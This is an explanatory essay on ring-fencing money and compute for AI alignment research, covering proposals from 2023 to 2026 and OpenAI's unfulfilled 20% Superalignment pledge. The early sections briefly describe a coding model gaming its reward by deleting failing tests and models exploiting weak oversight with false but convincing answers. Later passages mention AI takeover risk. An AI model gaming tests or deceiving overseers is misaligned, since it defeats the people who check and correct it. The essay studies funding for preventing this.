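# Reserving money and compute for alignment research in public AI programs

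## What it means to reserve money or compute for alignment research

A reserved share is a fixed fraction of a budget or of computing power that its holder may use only for a named purpose. Officials also call it a ring-fence or a set-aside. In AI, the usual purpose is research on making AI systems safe. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to such research in 2023. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on companies and public funders to give it at least a third of their AI research budgets. A legislature could also impose a reserved share on a public AI program, meaning AI research, development or computing that a government pays for or directs.

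Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and study AI systems. They often measure it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

### Alignment, safety and capability research

A team that tries a new mix of training data to help a coding model fix more bugs is doing capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able. In training, deleting a failing test might earn the model as much reward as repairing the program, and the model might start deleting tests. A team that looks for a way to train out this habit is doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Checking whether the model could break into a hospital's network, and building a filter to block requests for such help, is also safety research. But it has little to do with alignment, since a model that helps an attacker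 may be doing exactly what its user intends. Safety research is the wider category, which includes alignment, testing for dangerous abilities, monitoring and protection against misuse.

Some researchers define these categories differently. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors, describe safety research as work to make AI trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". They include work to harden society against AI failures, and they warn that other authors use different definitions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to treating alignment as part of safety. In safety-critical engineering, a system that does what its designers intended can still hurt people, so a separate process has to look for ways it could do so. The choice of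 term affects what a reservation can fund. A program could spend money reserved for "safety" entirely on misuse filters and none on alignment, but it could not spend money reserved for "alignment" on those filters.

Safety work also needs a different kind of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that capability researchers succeed by showing something a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, and for them the 0.1% of cases that failed matter more than the 99.9% that went well. Showing that a system doesn't fail takes a lot of compute. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, and if the tasks are long pieces of software work, each one occupies chips for a long time.

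A developer's safety teams need the same compute that it uses to serve customers and build stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand for it has historically exceeded what the company had. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) concludes that compute used for safety neither serves customers nor advances the frontier. Gan's model starts with 50% of compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers, though these are assumptions for a scenario, not measurements. Safety and capability research also draw on the same staff, because someone who can run a large training experiment can run it for either purpose, and the same budget pays the salary.

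### The five parts of a reserved share

A pledge to reserve "twenty percent for safety" specifies only a fraction. To work out how much that is and whether a program has delivered it, we also need to know the base (the total the percentage is taken from), the period over which the program must deliver, which work qualifies, and who can enforce the pledge.

The base, meaning the total to which a reserved percentage applies, causes the most problems when a drafter leaves it vague. A hypothetical government AI laboratory has $1 billion a year. It spends $700 million on compute: $400 million to run finished models for other agencies, $270 million for experiments, and $30 million for the final training run of its new model. It spends another $200 million on research staff and $100 million on buildings, security and administration.

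| Base | Size of the base | 20% of it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole budget | $1,000 million | $200 million |
| All compute | $700 million | $140 million |
| Research budget (research compute and research staff) | $500 million | $100 million |
| Research compute (experiments and final run) | $300 million | $60 million |
| The final training run | $30 million | $6 million |

The same percentage can produce sums that differ by a factor of more than thirty, depending on what it is a percentage of. Likewise, a director who gives safety $60 million can truthfully report it as 6% of the budget, 20% of research compute, or twice the cost of the final training run.

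The proportions in that example are plausible. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. A fifth of the total would have been $1 billion, while a fifth of the spending on final runs would have been $96 million. These figures measure dollars, and the same spending can buy different amounts of computation because some jobs use their chips more efficiently than others. Outsiders may also be unable to calculate a given base. Epoch AI, for example, could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs when it broke down AI companies' spending by category.

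The base of a percentage also needs a date. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a developer's compute grows fourfold each year and it reserves 20% of what it has today without adding more, the reservation falls to 5% of its compute after one year and 1.25% after two. OpenAI worded its pledge this way, as a share of the compute it had secured to date. If the pledge is instead a share of whatever compute the developer has at the time, the percentage stays the same and the amount grows with the total.

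The period over which a share is averaged limits how long a program can put off safety research. With a 20% share averaged over a year, a program could comply by doing no safety research until October and then giving it 80% of its resources for three months. In Gan's model, this would be worse than starting earlier, because safety knowledge lowers every later risk and so is worth more the earlier it arrives.

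Projects that make a model both safer and more capable are hard to classify. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count any compute that improves capability as capability compute, regardless of its other effects. A program that counted the same projects as safety work would report a higher safety share without changing how it used its compute.

Whoever enforces a reservation needs to see the accounts and be able to act on them. Publishing a figure is much weaker than enforcement. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a clear base (research and development compute), fraction (about 6%) and period (July 13 to 20), but the figure records what the company did in one week and does not commit it to doing the same again. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*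 says the company plans to have independent evaluators monitor measures of this kind. The evaluators could reveal a shortfall, but correcting it would require someone able to take chips or money away from another team.

### Money keeps, machine time does not

Reserving $20 million and reserving $20 million worth of compute look like the same act, and in practice they behave quite differently.

A safety program can use money to hire people, rent machines, buy data or fund a university group, and it can keep what it doesn't spend for as long as the law allows. Unused GPU-hours can't be saved. A cluster of 1,000 chips yields about 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, so a 20% share is roughly 1.75 million. If the safety team spends the first half of the year hiring, half of those hours are lost before work begins, unless somebody agrees to replace them from later capacity. Some loss is normal. Dean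 and Larsen give idle compute its own category, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work, and it makes up 7% of the total in their worked example. A drafter therefore has to specify whether idle reserved time counts as delivered.

A program could also meet its share by giving safety teams its oldest chips. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that the computing a dollar of AI chips provides grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. If that trend holds, three-year-old chips provide well under half as much computing per dollar as new ones. To account for this, a program can convert the hours on every chip into a common unit before adding them up, as Dean and Larsen propose.

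The team could receive its 20% share as 200 of the 1,000 chips all year, or as all 1,000 chips for 73 days. Only the second option allows an experiment that needs the entire cluster at once, while the first suits a team that runs many small tests and wants results every week. Dedicating hardware to one use also carries a risk. In the filing that Gan cites, Anthropic warns that it may end up holding leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

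Nor can one resource simply stand in for the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and that compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under the formula, doubling both labor and compute doubles progress, while doubling compute alone raises it by about 37%. The formula describes AI software in general, and its exact exponents shouldn't be relied on for alignment work, but a government that reserved compute without funding salaries would face a similar limit. Alignment may depend more on people than other AI research does. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute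 a company gives to safety does not directly measure its effort, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

An advantage of reserving compute is that outsiders can check how it is used. Machines log their jobs, whereas payroll records don't show that a researcher spent half the week on safety. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. The logs show that a job ran and how many chips it used, but they don't establish what the job was for.

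### The case for a reservation and the case against

Supporters start from the economics of public goods. Suppose a method for catching deceptive models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of ten developers $3 million. It is worth $30 million in all, but no developer has a reason to pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to do so. Casper and Mindermann treat much of safety research as an area of mutual interest in this sense, where even competitors lose little by sharing, and they observe that investment in capability still outpaces investment in safety. Competition adds to the problem because a developer that moves chips to safety while its rivals do not may fall behind. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that companies, militaries and governments may cut corners on safety to gain an advantage. If a reservation binds every competitor, none can get ahead by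 skimping on safety. Within a single organization, a reservation also keeps urgent deadlines from drawing resources away from slow research.

Critics reply that nobody knows the right fraction in advance, and that it will not stay right for long. In a year with few promising safety projects, a program must still spend the money, whether on weak proposals or on capability projects relabeled as safety. If a dangerous behavior then turns up in a new model, the team may need several times its allotment. Managers may also come to treat the required share as a maximum. If the rule requires 20%, a director who would have given 30% has a reason to stop at 20% and can cite the rule when asked for more, and a budget office can use the same figure to justify cuts. These critics think a program would do better to state what safety results it needs before it builds a stronger model, and let its managers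 find the resources.

### If a government runs the frontier

Today each AI company decides for itself how to split money and compute between capability and safety research. A researcher who cannot get compute at one company can try another, and private donors and public agencies fund work that the companies neglect. If a government took over frontier development, or directed it closely, a single chain of command would set the split for the whole effort in a single budget. If it chose badly, no competitor would offset the mistake. Researchers who disagreed might have nowhere else to take their work, especially if secrecy rules kept them from the models.

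Such a takeover would end the race between domestic companies, but not the race with other countries. It would also remove part of the argument for binding all the companies to one share. In Gan's model, which comes close to this arrangement, a single regulator limits how a single laboratory divides its compute, and a deadline represents the threat of being overtaken by a rival. The regulator's only aim is to keep the risk of catastrophe as low as the limits on delay and lost services allow. A real official in that position would answer to a president or minister who also wants the stronger system by a certain date. The official could meet that date by taking chips from the safety team, unless a law or somebody outside the chain of command prevented it.

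## The proposed shares and where their numbers come from

OpenAI made its 20% pledge in July 2023. That October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on governments as well as companies to set aside a larger share in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*.

### A third of the research budget

The 24 authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount they described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities."

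The share here is a fraction of the AI research budget. For the hypothetical government laboratory described earlier, that budget is $500 million of a $1 billion total, so a third is $167 million. In *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, a news brief in the Canadian outlet The Logic, Hemmadi (2023) described the proposal as a call for at least a third of "their budgets". If that means total budgets, the laboratory's share would be $333 million.

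Bengio and colleagues request the spending share in their discussion of technical research, separately from their legal demands, such as model registration and licences for exceptionally capable systems. The request has no deadline, and nobody would enforce it.

They gave reasons for spending more on safety, but no calculation that produces the figure of one-third. They argued that developers spend vast resources on capability and far less on safety. They also argued that some problems are unlikely to go away as models improve, because a more capable model is also better at exploiting weak oversight, for example by producing false but convincing answers, and that solutions have to be ready before the largest risks appear. Someone could accept all of these arguments and still think the right share was 15% or 60%.

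The phrase "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities" does not quite match a one-third share for safety. If a research budget covers only safety and capability work, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capability. The two sums are equal only if another third goes to something else, such as applying existing models to weather forecasting or medicine. A public science funder may well have a budget like that, but a company competing to build stronger models probably doesn't. "Comparable" may also mean only that the two sums are of the same order of magnitude.

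Hemmadi reports that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio of safety to capability as high as one to one, which is half of a budget that covers only those two. A floor of a third is a weaker demand, although a funder that gave half would also meet it. The lower figure may partly reflect the need for all 24 authors to agree on it.

The request barely changed between versions of the paper. In a revision, Bengio and colleagues kept the sentence word for word but expanded the preceding list of research problems to include methods for reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect. The version that Science published in May 2024 keeps the fraction, the two groups addressed, and the comparison with capability funding. It also ties the money to the listed research challenges, which makes it clearer what the third should pay for. No version reserves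 part of the third for alignment, so a company could comply by spending all of it on bias and misuse.

The University of Oxford's May 2024 press release for the Science paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, puts safety at an estimated 1–3% of AI publications. Publications are only a rough measure of spending because companies don't publish much of their research, but the estimate suggests that a third would have been a very large increase. It doesn't explain why the share should be a third rather than more. The press release also compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion, but that comparison is about funding regulators and has no bearing on how a laboratory should divide its research. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the paper, called a third "the minimum".

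### The joint statement of Chinese and Western scientists

A week after the October paper, scientists from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe also asked for a third. They had met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, a partner in the meeting, gives their statement in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories ask the leading developers to make "a minimum spending commitment of one third" of their AI research and development to safety. They also ask government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

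This request differs from the one in the paper, especially for governments. The public money would go to universities and nonprofits, so a state laboratory could not meet the share by paying its own safety team. It could also fund governance research, which need not be technical. And the signatories do not say what total the government's share should be calculated from. A government that spends $3 billion a year on AI research might take the request to mean $1 billion for outside safety and governance research, or a third of what it already gives to universities and nonprofits for AI, which could be far less.

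In the Chinese version, developers are to put a third of their AI research funds into AI safety *research*. The English version has only "AI safety", so a developer could try to count the running costs of its misuse filters toward that third.

The two documents share many signatories, so they are not independent support for the same number. Bengio, Hadfield, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed both, while Hinton signed only the paper.

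### Minimum shares of compute

By 2026 the main proposals concerned compute, and many of their supporters also wanted to slow capability research. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. A week later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published ideas for pacing development within the United States in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes these ideas as tentative and the result of most of a week's work.

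One of their options would require each company to devote a minimum share of its compute to outside customers, for example 70%, and another to safety research whose code and results it publishes, for example 25%. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. They acknowledge that a high enough minimum for customers would slow frontier AI progress on its own, but they recommend both minimums to balance feasibility and safety.

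The 25% applies to all of a company's compute, including what customers use, so safety would get five sixths of the compute that customers don't use. For the hypothetical laboratory, with $700 million of compute, the plan would provide $175 million for safety research, close to the $167 million that a third of the research budget would provide. But it would leave only $35 million of compute for capability research, while the 2023 proposal would allow up to $333 million for capability, including staff. Two plans that reserve almost the same amount for safety can therefore have very different effects on how fast a program builds stronger models.

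Under the publication rule, auditors don't have to decide which projects count as safety. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would pay for the whole experiment and then share the result with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues note a drawback: a company may keep its newest code and algorithms out of safety experiments for fear of leaking them, and so learn less about its real systems. They would begin with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability. They would then adjust the disclosure rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to something like 25%.

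In their modeling, they assume that the 25% of compute for safety would still advance capability as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research. An hour of safety compute would then advance capability a fifth as much as an hour of capability compute. A government that wanted to reserve compute without speeding up frontier capability progress would need to know whether this assumption was roughly right.

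They recommend starting a pilot now, with a safety minimum of roughly 5–20%. They are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time AI fully automates software engineering, and their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. If the milestone is very near, they would start aggressive pacing at once.

Even so, Lifland and colleagues would prefer a system in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and the government caps it. They argue that fixed percentages gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the time is least valuable. A risk cap would also reward a company for using a safer but more expensive design. They still see an advantage in compute shares, because a government would find it harder to punish one company through a fixed percentage that applies to all of them than through an assessor's judgment.

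They also believe that the US government could require pacing today, with little setup. Some readers disagreed in comments on the AI Futures Project's site. One argued that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, and that the government would have to stretch the Defense Production Act, a law for making factories produce more, to order companies to do less. Another pointed out that the deepest access any outside evaluator has had to an AI company was voluntary, and that the company could withdraw it. These comments are not legal opinions, and they concern private companies, whereas a legislature that pays for its own AI laboratory can attach conditions to the money.

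By November the same group was proposing a cap on capability research. The proposal builds on a disclosure scheme in Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), under which companies report how they use their compute and auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would add about a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

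A cap on compute for capability research does not guarantee much for safety. In the illustration, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, which frees 45 percentage points. Customer service to users of the models takes 32 of those points, rising from 19% to 51%. Research that does not advance capability gains 7 points, rising from 4% to 11%, and the filters that check for misuse gain about as much. A company could comply with the cap and use all the freed compute to serve customers, in which case alignment researchers would gain time but no additional compute.

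### Amodei's case for time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues for slowing down. In an essay earlier in the fall of 2026, he proposed that companies admit evaluators with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation to follow up on that essay. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier; they do not include a spending share. Amodei still opposes halting AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

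In Gan's summary, Amodei argues in part that developers should use the extra time from slower development for safety research. Extra time can partly replace a larger share of compute. Suppose a company with constant total compute gives 5% to safety and delays its next model from 12 months to 18. It can then do 50% more safety research before the model arrives, the same increase it would get by raising the share to 7.5% and keeping the original date.

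But a delay doesn't reserve those six months for alignment research. Capability researchers can use them to prepare a better training run, and the model that arrives in month 18 may be stronger and harder to make safe than the one due in month 12. For a public program, a delay would protect alignment research only if it came with a limit on capability work or a reserved share.

### A quarter of compute and the nuclear analogy

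*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post of November 19 on the forum LessWrong, has the most precise trigger of the proposals. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks into one scale. ptd wants companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on that scale, and more as models go beyond it. If companies won't volunteer, ptd wants governments to press them. The post doesn't specify whether the quarter applies to all compute or only to research compute. For the hypothetical laboratory, the commitment would be $175 million in the first case and $75 million in the second.

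The trigger of 205 is based on a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion. For AI, the post uses the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which it describes as arguably the most damaging attack so far, at $3–6 billion. According to the post, the strongest public model at the time scored 169. The post then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because a 5-point gain used to accompany a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete. Going from $4.5 billion, the middle of the Binance range, to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points, which added to 169 gives 205.

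The author admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the trigger is very sensitive to it. If danger doubled every 3 points, the trigger would fall to about 191. If it doubled every 10 points, the trigger would be about 242. That is far above 210, the level at which AI would outperform top experts at nearly all cognitive work, according to the forecast the post cites.

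The 25% figure comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs "at the lower bound", and 25% is the midpoint. The post links two documents as support. One is a summary of answers from reactor vendors, in which the post directs readers to Hitachi's answer. This is thin support for a claim about the whole industry. And if 20–30% is a lower bound, 25% understates safety's share of the costs.

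Even if the range is right, it is weak evidence about research spending. Capital cost is what a utility pays to build a plant, and the safety share covers items such as containment buildings, backup pumps and emergency generators, which engineers already know how to design. The nearest equivalent in AI is the protection around a finished model, such as misuse filters and monitoring. Alignment researchers are still looking for methods that work, and the price of known equipment is a poor guide to the cost of finding them. A better comparison would be the share of nuclear research budgets that went to reactor safety when the technology was young.

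Nuclear regulators also generally set requirements for what a plant must withstand, rather than telling a utility to spend a quarter of its capital on safety. The cost follows from those requirements. If engineers design a reactor that can cool itself without pumps, safety's share of the cost may fall while the plant gets safer. So the nuclear example fits better with the view of critics who want a program to meet safety requirements and find whatever resources that takes.

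At most, the analogy suggests that an industry can spend a quarter of its construction costs on safety and still build. The post's political argument for 25% is more persuasive. ptd calls the figure obviously insufficient and compares it unfavorably with plans that would hold research compute below 20%. But ptd argues that companies might agree to it, and that a commitment with a concrete trigger would set a precedent for stricter ones.

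### No government has adopted a share, as far as is known

No government appears to have adopted any of these shares, either as a rule for companies or for its own AI spending. Lawmakers have mostly regulated how developers manage risk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts three US states with laws on frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle severe risks. ARI wants the federal government to set minimum standards for those frameworks. Such rules can make a developer do more safety work, but the developer still decides how much to budget for it.

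The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes something closer to a reservation. Once automated AI research passed a risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and talent from the risky activities into either research that makes automation safer or wider adoption of AI. A company could therefore follow the proposal without putting any resources into safety research.

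The 2026 plans are rules for companies, some imposed by the government and others voluntary at first. The 2023 appeals do address governments, but mainly as funders of research. They don't settle whether a state laboratory building its own frontier model should follow the rule for public funders or the one for developers.

| Proposal | Base | Fraction | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
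| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023, and the Science version of 2024 | AI research budgets of major tech companies and public funders | At least a third for safety and ethical use | None | None; an appeal |
| Joint statement published by CHAI, October 2023 | Developers' AI research spending; base for governments unstated | At least a third for safety; "the same proportion" from governments | None | Developers' own commitment |
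| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | All of a company's compute | About 5% for published safety research at first, later perhaps 25%, with perhaps 70% for customers | Pilot now; aggressive pacing by the time AI automates software engineering | Federal requirement, outside auditors and publication |
| Amodei, fall 2026 | None; the resource is time | None | Not tied to a share | Proposed legislation and embedded evaluators |
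| Dean and Larsen, November 2026 | All of a company's compute | At most 15% for capability research | January 2027 in their estimate | Audited disclosures, voluntary at first |
| ptd, November 2026 | Compute, total or research unspecified | 25% for safety, then rising | A score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Company commitments or government pressure |

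## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured by then. By the end of May 2024, the company had broken up the team, and people familiar with the team's work had told a reporter that it never received close to that share.

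### The wording of the promise

OpenAI stated the pledge twice, in different words, in its announcement *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It first said it was starting a team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Later, it spread the same 20% over four years and assigned it to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It then called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

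The first version reads as a promise of compute to the team, while the second promises it for work on a problem, so other teams could claim part of it. Both versions cover only aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work would be in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation and bias. A misuse filter for ChatGPT would therefore not count toward the 20% under either version.

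"Secured" is also vague. OpenAI rents nearly all of its machines from cloud companies, so the word could mean only the chips it was using in July 2023 or also those that suppliers had agreed to deliver later. The announcement gives no quantity.

The research plan needed a lot of compute because the team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at large scale to do the rest of the work. Leike said at the launch that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). He left out the words "secured to date," as did many later descriptions of the pledge. The omission was important because OpenAI's compute was about to grow enormously, and the pledge covered only a share of what it had already secured.

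### A fixed amount in a growing company

Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article in the business magazine Fortune. One of them said that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

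Suppose that OpenAI's annual compute was 100 units in the first year and tripled every year after that. The pledge would still be a share of the first 100 units, because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had already secured. The last row of the table shows what the pledge would have meant if its base had grown with OpenAI's compute.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Amount over four years |
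|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 units |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 units |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 units |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 20 units |
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 units |

Someone who took "20% of compute" at face value would have expected 800 units, but the announcement can be read as promising as little as 20. Even on the more generous reading of a fixed base, alignment would get less than 1% of the company's compute by the fourth year. Saving most of the compute for the end would have suited a plan to build an automated researcher first and scale it up later, but it doesn't help much either, since 14 units is half a percent of the fourth year's total.

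The assumed tripling is close to what happened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures to put the company's capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power grew faster than that because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to about 1.74 million in those two years. A fifth of the 2023 total would be 20,600 H100 equivalents, or 1.2% of the total at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, the year the pledge runs out. If it reaches 12 gigawatts, a figure Epoch AI uses as an illustration, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be about 0.3% of it.

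By the same estimates, if the pledge means 5% a year, OpenAI owes the equivalent of 20,600 H100s running for one year, which its whole fleet at the end of 2025 could deliver in a little over four days. If it means 20% a year, the fleet would need about 17 days. These numbers are rough, because nobody outside the company knows how much compute it had secured in July 2023, and the true figure could be well above or below the year-end estimate. But they suggest that OpenAI could keep its promise to the letter with so little of its compute that doing so would be almost no evidence of its priorities.

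### What the team received

According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI never set the 20% aside. The team got its chips through the ordinary compute budget, which managers revised every quarter, and its allocation was far below the promised share. Between budget rounds, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

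A fifth of the company's fleet at the end of 2023 would have been more than 800 H100s for each of the roughly 25 people on the team near its end. The team may not have been able to use that many, but it kept asking for more chips, so it evidently could have used more than it had. It published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

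The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work at the company, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the firing and its aftermath made an existing problem worse, and OpenAI was already failing to keep its pledge while Sutskever, one of its most powerful people, was running the team.

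In mid-May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned the next day. Leike explained his resignation in posts on X, which CNN (2024) reported. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute," and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI confirmed to CNN that it had begun to dissolve the team in recent weeks, before either resignation became public, and was moving its members into other research groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left the company by August.

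In a 2026 investigation of OpenAI, The New Yorker reported that the team had received only around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. Tech Brew does not specify whether that is a percentage of OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or of the larger total it had by 2024.

Leike said publicly that the team was short of compute, and OpenAI confirmed that the team had ended. The claims that its requests were refused and that it never came near 20% rest on Kahn's unnamed sources. These sources may have had grievances, and researchers generally think they deserve more compute. But they also took a risk by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements had allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticized it, though Altman said it had never done so and was changing the paperwork. Six people agreed on the main point, and one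 of the team's leaders complained publicly of the same problem. This is fairly strong evidence that the team was short of compute, but the exact figure of 1–2% is less certain.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge. If the pledge allowed most of the compute to come near the end of the four years, which run until July 2027, a share of 1–2% in the first year is compatible with it, and no one could yet prove a breach. But nobody gave the team a schedule for the rest, and OpenAI disbanded it with more than three years to go. OpenAI broke the pledge if it was made to the team, as the opening of the announcement suggests. If OpenAI instead pledged to use a certain amount of compute for superintelligence alignment anywhere in the company by 2027, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke the pledge.

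### OpenAI's answers

Altman answered Leike's posts by agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do" and promising to do it. In a longer joint statement that Kahn quotes, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, described an approach based on rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this as a shift in emphasis from theoretical work on future models to the models OpenAI was then developing. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNN that spreading the researchers across the company would help it reach its superalignment goals.

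That arrangement is defensible because researchers who work alongside the people training new models see problems early and can get fixes into the product, while a separate team may end up studying systems that nobody uses. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the idea seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The arrangement also makes a reserved share of compute much harder to check, because there is no longer a separate team whose chips can be counted.

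On July 22, 2024, five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to devote "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety." They asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, to give the percentage it was actually devoting to such research.

The senators' letter is an example of how not to ask about a compute pledge. The senators left out the pledge's limit to compute already secured and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety. They also asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. Altman then restated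 the promise as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company" in an August 1 post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

Altman presented this as what the company had said the previous July. That is partly fair, since OpenAI had written then that it expected many teams to contribute, but their contributions were meant to go toward aligning superintelligence. "Safety efforts" could also cover the work on misuse, bias and current products, which the announcement had listed separately and OpenAI would have had to do anyway. The pledge became easy to meet without any new alignment research, because its purpose was wider and the compute it was measured against was shrinking relative to the company.

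### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has delivered under the pledge, or what share of its compute goes to safety.

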